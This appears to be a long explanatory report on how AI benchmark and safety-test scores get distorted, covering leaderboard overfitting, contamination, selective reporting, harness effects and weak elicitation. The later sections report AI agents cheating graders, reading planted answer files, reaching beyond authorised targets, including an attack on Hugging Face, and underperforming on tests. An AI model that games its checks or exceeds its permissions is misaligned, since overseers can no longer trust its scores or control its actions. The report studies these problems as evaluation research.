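With 1,000 test items, the margin of error is 6.4 percentage points for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many models adds only 1.6 points. But if each submission can depend on earlier scores and the leaderboard reports every score precisely, the worst-case error grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. A hundred times as many submissions then makes the error ten times larger, until the score reaches its ceiling.

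### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less about each submission's score. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. If the margin is 1 point and the current best is 70, submissions that score 55 and 70.6 both get "70", and one that scores 72.3 gets "72".

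The attack above then yields very little, because most random sheets produce no new information. A score can climb from 0 to 100 in steps of at least 1 point only about 100 times, however many submissions a team makes. This caps the number of different histories the team could have seen, and Blum and Hardt use the cap to prove that the error in the best score grows no faster than about:

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

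No method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k / n). These expressions give growth rates without constants, so they don't translate directly into percentage points.

In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, scores on a standard leaderboard became strongly biased, while those from a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically stayed close to the true values. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as the originals, so honest teams would have lost little.

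The method has limits as a safeguard for safety tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the method needs more test data when a participant holds more accounts. The method also gives an accurate score only for the best submission so far, while a regulator needs to know how every released model performed.

The protection weakens further when a leaderboard has several criteria and users can choose their own weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies this case. A model that sets no record on the average may set one when a user gives most of the weight to biology, which means many more submissions earn feedback. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set size needed in the worst case still grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of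 that logarithm, the worst-case size grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four collections of language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two existing models, and combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the combined router came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in an average of 49% of trials. That average rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed the full results of every router that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every criterion. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

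### How much overfitting researchers have found

The best-known checks found much less overfitting than the worst case allows. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for a collection of small photographs that researchers had used for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which is evidence that years of reuse did not cause the fall. Reuse should have affected newer models most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from.

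*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports the same pattern for ImageNet, a larger image benchmark. Accuracy fell on the new test, but the models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The study attributes the fall to slightly harder images. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs et al. compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Teams could check the public ranking repeatedly, but the organisers scored the data for the final ranking only once. Roelofs et al. found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

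In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against tuning on the test. They trained 36,000 small image and language models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of training settings, then chose the best one twice, once using separate validation data and once using the test itself. Choosing on the test inflated scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On the small photographs, the two methods picked the same settings in nearly half the runs. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test, but a developer who did this while its competitors didn't would still gain.

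One plausible reason for these results is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred submissions may amount to far fewer distinct attempts. Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

Probably not all of this carries over to large language models. The image classifiers learned from a fixed training set that was separate from the test, whereas a language model's training data may contain the test items. Language-model developers can also change far more than 30 settings, including what data they collect, and they have more money at stake in the rankings. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that developers now design models to get top benchmark scores, and it treats the rapid saturation of new benchmarks as a sign of overfitting. That is weak evidence,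 because a rapid gain in real ability would saturate a benchmark just as fast. Testing models on new items of matched difficulty can distinguish overfitting from a real gain.

Even if the older results carry over, they are more reassuring about rankings than about thresholds. The image models stayed in the same order while their accuracy fell by several points. A shift that size, whether from overfitting or from slightly harder questions, can undermine a safety argument that depends on a model scoring above or below a fixed line.

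### Effort moves to what the test counts

Even an accurate score can also do harm by changing what developers work on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models this problem with an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a larger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers according to test scores, which could lead them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

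A simplified version applies to AI developers. A company puts effort *m* into refusing the kinds of request that a benchmark tests, and effort *u* into safe behaviour over long conversations, which no benchmark tests. It gains *r* per unit of measured effort, through publicity and sales, and *s* per unit of unmeasured effort, through its long-term reputation and its staff's convictions. The two kinds of work compete for the same people and computing time:

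cost = ½m² + ½u² + c × m × u

Here *c* shows how strongly they compete. As long as neither amount is negative, the company does best by choosing:

m = (r − c × s) / (1 − c²)

u = (s − c × r) / (1 − c²)

With *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the company puts 0.67 units of effort into each kind of work when the benchmark reward is 1. If the reward rises to 1.5, effort on measured work doubles to 1.33 and effort on unmeasured work halves to 0.33. At a reward of 2, effort on unmeasured work falls to zero. The company's benchmark score rises throughout, and the rise reflects real work, but an attacker who can choose the weakest area will have an easier time.

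The result reverses if *c* is negative, meaning that work on one problem makes the other easier. For instance, better tools for finding harmful training data might help with both single requests and long conversations. A stronger reward for the measured area would then improve the unmeasured one too. Adding a benchmark for long conversations would also help, although developers would still have reason to neglect whatever the benchmarks didn't cover.

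### High scores for safety, low scores for danger

Developers want different results from different safety tests. A high refusal or honesty score helps to sell a model. A low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge can help a developer rule out dangerous capabilities and so avoid expensive safeguards or a delayed release. However, a company that sells security tools may want a high hacking score to advertise its model's skills.

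Someone who wants a low score can get one just by choosing which result to report. Suppose a developer tests one model with ten combinations of prompt, tools and time limit that all give the same score on average, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, as before. The lowest result will be about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points below the model's average. Poor elicitation can lower the score much further.

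Contamination also has opposite effects on the two kinds of test. A model may look safer than it is if it has trained on the items of an honesty test, and more dangerous than it is if it has trained on the items of a hacking test. The second effect can cause a false alarm, but it makes a low score on a hacking test more convincing.

Tests of safe behaviour and tests of dangerous capability therefore need different defences. For tests of safe behaviour, evaluators need items that the developer has not seen, along with tests that penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. Hidden items do little to protect a test of dangerous capability, because a developer can make a model fail unfamiliar questions by giving it too little time. The main defence for these tests is for evaluators to do their own elicitation. Reporting the highest of several results, as Anthropic did for its biology tests,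 also helps, because it tends to overstate ability, which is safer than understating it.

### Benchmarks as targets

Some people who work on AI safety want developers to optimise for safety benchmarks. Machine-learning researchers have long competed on shared tests, and a problem with a clear score attracts more work than one without. On this view, developers who lack good safety benchmarks compete on general ability alone, and even an imperfect benchmark could do more good than harm.

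BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, estimates that about half of the evaluations published with major models measure general abilities and the other half measure dangerous ones. It wants more tests of abilities that would make the world safer, such as detecting network intrusions, speeding up vaccine development, checking facts and helping with safety research. Test designers could find suitable tasks by asking safety researchers to log everything that AI tools do badly for them.

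BlueDot also wants developers to train on such tests. A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of tasks whose scores feed back into a model's training, and BlueDot points out that a good benchmark already contains most of what such an environment needs. The scoring rubric becomes the reward, and the test cases become the training tasks. Training this way deliberately optimises for a score, so all the problems above can arise, but it can still improve the model if the tasks are close enough to the work people want done.

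Software repair is a promising subject for a benchmark that people will optimise for. Suppose each task asks a model to fix a security flaw in a real program, and the grader checks that known attacks no longer work and that the program still does its job. A model that learns to pass thousands of varied tasks like this has probably learned to repair software, because there are few easier ways to pass. A fixed list of harmful requests is a much worse target, because a model can learn the list's wording instead of learning to refuse harmful requests in general.

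BlueDot adds a caution similar to the one about safetywashing. Training a model to write better Python improves a general ability, but training it to use TransformerLens, a library for studying how language models work internally, removes a specific obstacle to safety research. Some of the proposed targets also have harmful uses. A model that is good at finding flaws to repair may also be good at finding flaws to exploit, so the developer would still have to run the hacking tests.

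Tests of dangerous capability are poor targets for optimisation. A developer who trains a model to fail a hacking test may teach it to give wrong answers while leaving the underlying skill intact, and an attacker might recover that skill with further training.

Once a developer trains a model on a benchmark, the benchmark's scores are no longer good evidence about the model. A developer could train on 800 of the software repairs, but would need a separate test to show that the model can protect real systems, ideally using flaws that other people discovered after training ended. If scores rise on the training tasks but stay flat on the new ones, the developer has raised the benchmark score without making the model better at protecting systems.

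## How developers can raise scores without improving the model

A developer that deliberately trains a model on a benchmark knows to discount the score. Discounting it is harder when test items have entered the training data unnoticed, or when the score depends on choices that a results table leaves out. Researchers have measured several of these effects, but mostly on tests of mathematics, coding, puzzles and chat. There is much less evidence from safety tests.

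### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where benchmarks and discussions of them are easy to find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways test items get into training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. They may also fine-tune a model on question-and-answer sets that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately add test items to climb a leaderboard. Only deliberate inclusion is cheating, but accidental inclusion can raise the score just as much, so proving intent takes evidence from the developer's records or staff.

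Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions that match the old ones in difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. One problem asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends three-page letters to two friends twice a week. For the new test, GSM1k, human writers looked at three old problems and wrote others that took a similar number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. The final test contains 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems.

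The new problems closely matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. The new test was therefore no harder, and a model that did worse on it had probably overfitted to the old one.

The worst-affected models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Chance can't explain a drop that large, because a score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Almost all the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of one. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic as well as some of the test.

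Zhang and colleagues also measured how much probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k items, which should be higher if the model trained on them. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops. But the squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so memorisation of the exact text probably explains just part of the overfitting.

The leading models may have done well because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the test. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. GSM1k was also too easy to reveal much about the best models, some of which scored over 95% on GSM8k. A model that solves 95% of new problems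 can gain at most five percentage points from having seen the old ones.

Training data can lead a model to test answers even after developers remove exact copies of the test items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and text generated by other models can remain. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how common semantic duplicates are in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. Semantic duplicates are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. For example, MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same job.

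The researchers searched a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages. Software found the closest matches, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Developers usually try to filter out contamination by looking for shared runs of text, but no filter the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A textbook exercise such as flattening a list will turn up in almost any large collection of code, which makes the MBPP figure less worrying than the CodeForces one. Even on CodeForces, though, the easier problems were the most likely to have duplicates.

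The search also found that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. This appears to have been an accident, and the team has since corrected it. Outsiders could find the copies because the training data was public, but most leading developers keep theirs secret.

### Training on tasks that resemble the test

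Developers can also raise a score by training the model on other items of the same kind as those in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles set in short stories, into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It stayed flat on TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR. However, Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so the test may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

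In a more realistic version of the experiment, duplicates made up about 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers had estimated for Olmo 3's data. Accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. This shows that contamination at that rate could raise MuSR scores, but the researchers had found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched, so it doesn't show that published scores are inflated. The fine-tuning experiments also used worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and material from the web rarely comes with answers that good.

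These results show a weakness in tests like GSM1k, which use new items in the style of an old benchmark. Such tests can detect memorisation of the old answers, but a model trained on questions in that style will do well on both sets.

Practice also helps on tests with no fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a user types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Although users can ask anything, developers can prepare for the test because they receive prompts that they can use in training, and many prompts recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the prompts that reached the AI company Cohere and found that about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the site's data.

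To see how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from the site, and used GPT-4o to compare each reply with one from another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the set of exam-style questions.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
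|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU scores fell slightly. The model may have become better at answering the kinds of question Arena's users ask, which would be a real improvement for them, but it had not gained general knowledge. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automatic judge and no human votes, so a gain there might not carry over to the live site. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena's prompts.

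### Picking the best of many private versions

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena. That score belonged to a version Meta had customised for conversation, which wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When Chatbot Arena adjusted for style, this version dropped to fifth, so presentation seems to account for part of its success. About a week after the release, the version that the public could download ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap between second and 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models had nearly the same score.

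Meta entered a customised model and disclosed this only in part. Its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The site's operators said in a statement, which Willison also quotes, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, reports that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, but that Meta had not explained that the result did not apply to the public model. The operators then tightened their policy.

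Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his remarks and notes that LeCun had almost nothing to do with the company's later language models. Both accounts can be true, because a company can choose the best version for each test without training any of them on the answers.

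Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested at least 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they didn't release, so they could pick the highest scorer. To see how much this might help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

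Arena's scores come from the share of votes each model wins. If model A leads model B by *d* points, the expected chance that A wins a vote between them is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that picks the highest of many noisy scores benefits from this noise. The margins were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points above their true level on average. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of the votes against a model scored at that true level, but it could raise a model several places in a crowded ranking.

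The gain also shrinks as new users vote on the released model. Arena puts it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it falls to zero as more votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report much larger but inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. They simulated these gains rather than measuring them on the site, and Arena points out that the results depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

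Choosing the top-scoring version gains a developer more when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Arena argues that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. This is a sound argument when the versions differ in quality, but not when one scores higher through luck or a style of reply that wins votes without being more useful.

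Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, while Arena is defending its ranking. Arena says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the selective publication of scores. Arena has since promised that if it tests more than ten versions of a new model in parallel before release, it will mark the model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 fresh votes. This would reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of customising a version for the test.

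### Choosing the harness, the attempts and the items

A developer can also change the score of a finished model by changing how the test runs. The research organisation Epoch AI tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Such a difference can be larger than the gap between two competing models.

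Prompts mattered much less on a simpler test. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The spread was not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when the settings stayed the same. A developer that ran the test ten times and published the best result could still gain a few points by chance.

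The rule for reading answers can also change a model's score. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis originally rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, the combined score of one Llama 4 model rose from 36 to 43 and another's from 49 to 50, The Decoder reports. The original rule had penalised one model far more than the other for how it worded its answers.

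The largest effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. Instead of relying on notes, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

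| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These results show how strongly the score depends on the harness. Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize ran both versions itself and published both with clear labels, so the results are not evidence of cheating. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do with its developer's tools.

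The confusion arose because many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used a different harness, Standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

Developers can also raise a score by giving the model several attempts at each task and counting any success. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks on its first try. If it has a 40% chance on every task, five independent tries raise its score to 92%. If it instead has an 80% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, five tries raise its score only to 50%. A reader who knows only the five-try score can't tell how reliable the model is. Extra attempts also cost money, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an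 estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test.

Developers sometimes leave out items as well. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how it did on the missing 23. Epoch AI's own tests use 484 problems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Omissions like these are innocent if the developer excludes the items before seeing the model's answers and tells readers.

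It can be hard to tell a fair test setup from a flattering one. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, describes an outside researcher who ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than the company had published. Reiter calls OpenAI's choice of setup gaming, though he accepts that the company could perhaps justify it. A large gap between two runs doesn't prove bad faith, since Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds alone changed scores by up to 15 points. OpenAI has since stopped recommending the benchmark and describes it as "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

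### Evidence from safety tests

None of these measurements comes from a test of harmful requests or dangerous abilities. Safety benchmarks probably have some of the same problems, because many of their prompts are public and developers want good results, but the size of the effect could be very different. Contamination could inflate refusal scores more easily than arithmetic scores, because a model has to learn hundreds of separate answers to an arithmetic test but may only need to learn to refuse anything that resembles the prompts in a refusal test.

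A refusal version of GSM1k would show whether models' scores depend on familiarity with the published requests. Evaluators would write new harmful requests, match them to the published ones in subject and severity, and compare how often each model refused the two sets. Hidden prompts aren't enough without this matching, because a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder. The matching would be less exact than in arithmetic, where the writers could count the steps in each problem.

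*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes testing a model on groups of paraphrases, because a benchmark that judges each prompt separately can miss cases where a small change in wording changes whether the model refuses. It applies the method to harmless requests, where such a change means that the model needlessly refuses some wordings. With harmful requests, it could mean that the model refuses the benchmark's wording but gives dangerous help when the request is worded differently.

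More direct evidence shows that a model can do well on a refusal benchmark without learning to recognise harm. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two training methods that led to similarly low rates of harmful answers on HarmBench. The researchers also tested harmless requests that look harmful. The original model refused 53% of these, compared with 66% after training with the researchers' own method and 99% after training with the rival method. The comparison favours the researchers' own method. The harmless requests were also unusually tricky, so the rival model may refuse far fewer everyday questions.

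A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety either. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the model Airavata refused about 41% of harmless requests but still complied with about 12% of harmful ones. Across the 21 models in the study, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.46 to 0.40. The larger analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests did tend to refuse more harmless ones.

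Developers also write some safety tests themselves. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This may be a real improvement in a behaviour that had caused harm. But OpenAI both designed the test and trained the model, and practice on similar tasks could also have lowered the rate. Outside evaluators could help distinguish the two explanations by writing different impossible tasks.

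### Weak elicitation and low scores

If a developer used a weak setup to get a low score on a test of dangerous capability, outsiders would struggle to prove it was deliberate, because limited time, old software and ordinary mistakes have the same effect. The best measurement of how much the setup can matter again comes from puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

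The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. The model then used about a sixth as much output text.

Suppose an evaluator made the same mistakes on a hacking test and treated any score below 20% as evidence that a model was safe. If the setup had the same effect as in the puzzle games, the model would score 13% and pass, while an attacker using the developer's ordinary product could get the equivalent of 38%. The effect might be smaller, since hacking tasks differ from puzzle games. But Anthropic reported that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance on an AI research test, so effects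 of this size aren't limited to games.

OpenAI investigated because the low score was surprising and made its model look bad. A developer has less reason to investigate a low score on a hacking test, because that score supports releasing the model. If developers look for faults in a test mainly when the result disappoints them, the faults that remain will tend to make models look safer than they are, even if everyone is honest.

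Technical failures also lower scores. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through different hosting companies, some returned errors, empty replies or answers that stopped partway through. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to hosts, did not send one host the correct setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at every level. In these comparisons, Epoch AI counted a request as failed if it still returned an error after three retries, though Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. An evaluator who did not check for these errors on a weapons test could mistake a faulty connection for a lack of ability. If a model would get 30 of 100 questions right, but errors erase a random third of its replies, its expected score falls from 30% to 20%.

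## How models distort their own test results

Faulty connections and weak setups distort a score regardless of how the model behaves. The model's behaviour during the test can also distort its score, making it too high or too low depending on what the test measures.

| What the model does | Test of dangerous ability | Test of safe behaviour | Areas it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the grader without doing the task | Model looks more dangerous than it is | Model looks safer than it is | Cyber offence, AI research, autonomy |
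| Recognises a test and changes its behaviour | Error can go either way | Model usually looks safer than it is | Honesty, resistance to misuse |
| Underperforms on purpose | Model looks less dangerous than it is | Model has little reason to do this | Cyber offence, biology, chemistry, AI research |

### Passing the grader without doing the task

An automatic grader checks only part of what a model did. If a programming task counts as solved when a set of checks passes, the model gets credit for anything that makes them pass. Many models learn through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits this method with many recent gains in reasoning, but says it can also lead models to look for hidden answer keys or copy a competitor's work.

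Agents have more opportunities than chatbots to distort their test results because they can search the web, open files and run programs. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the real situation. For example, a test may ask an agent to fix a bug when the project's version history already contains the fix. A multiple-choice biology test without tools offers few such opportunities.

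*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an audit in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the harnesses of eight influential agent benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer software. The researchers blame poor isolation between the agent and the software that grades it.

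The researchers designed their agent to exploit the tests, so the audit shows what these graders allow rather than how models usually behave. It also doesn't show that any developer's published score is false.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how models behave in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. All five models analysed attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

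These figures count attempts to cheat, so they don't mean that the models' scores were 8 to 14 points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating inflated its published results. The language model that searched the transcripts could have missed some attempts, so the true rate may be higher. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

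Models can go to extremes when a task is impossible. AISI once misconfigured a test so that no model could solve it, and one model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer in their cyber evaluation worked.

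### Three scores from one set of runs

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) had to do this in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

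| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the four count as failures, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if they count as successes.

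We can't tell from any of these rates how many of the four tasks the model could have solved honestly. Counting the four as failures assumes that a model that took a shortcut lacked the skill, so a developer who uses that figure to rule out a dangerous ability may underestimate the model. Discarding them can remove the most useful data, and METR lost all its results for several informative long tasks this way. Counting them as successes gives an upper limit for those ten tasks. The case for ruling out an ability is strongest if even that upper limit is below the danger threshold, but 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

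METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

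Some cheating is itself evidence of ability. If a model breaks into the software that runs a hacking test, it hasn't solved the intended task, but it has shown some hacking ability. Recording the run only as a failure would discard a result that matters to a cyber evaluation.

### CheatBench

Cheating that turns up during capability tests is hard to compare across models, because evaluators use different tasks and rules. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate test for cheating. The paper defines cheating as an attempt to violate the expectation of honest work that an assignment creates. An act can count as cheating even if the instructions don't forbid it, just as an employer who sets a work test doesn't have to list every way to copy from another candidate.

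In one task, an agent competes against other players to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. Data in the image file point to another file containing the reference coordinates. The agent cheats if it tries to read the coordinates, but not if it only notices the pointer. An attempt counts as cheating even if it fails or the agent later admits it.

The overall score is the average of ten categories, including mathematical research, protein design, creative writing and board games. Nine measure how often an agent attempts to cheat. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far its probability estimates shift towards the user's views. Among nine agents, the overall score ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The average does not show the large differences between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of mathematical research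 episodes and in none of the episodes in five other categories.

These percentages do not estimate how often the agents cheat in ordinary work. In several tasks, the checker rejects honest answers however good they are. The protein-design checker, for instance, accepts only the sequences in a colleague's planted file. An agent therefore fails repeatedly while a dishonest solution is available. This is a good test of whether the agent will cheat under those conditions, but it gives little indication of how often they arise. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test produced much lower rates, below 10% for each of the five best models.

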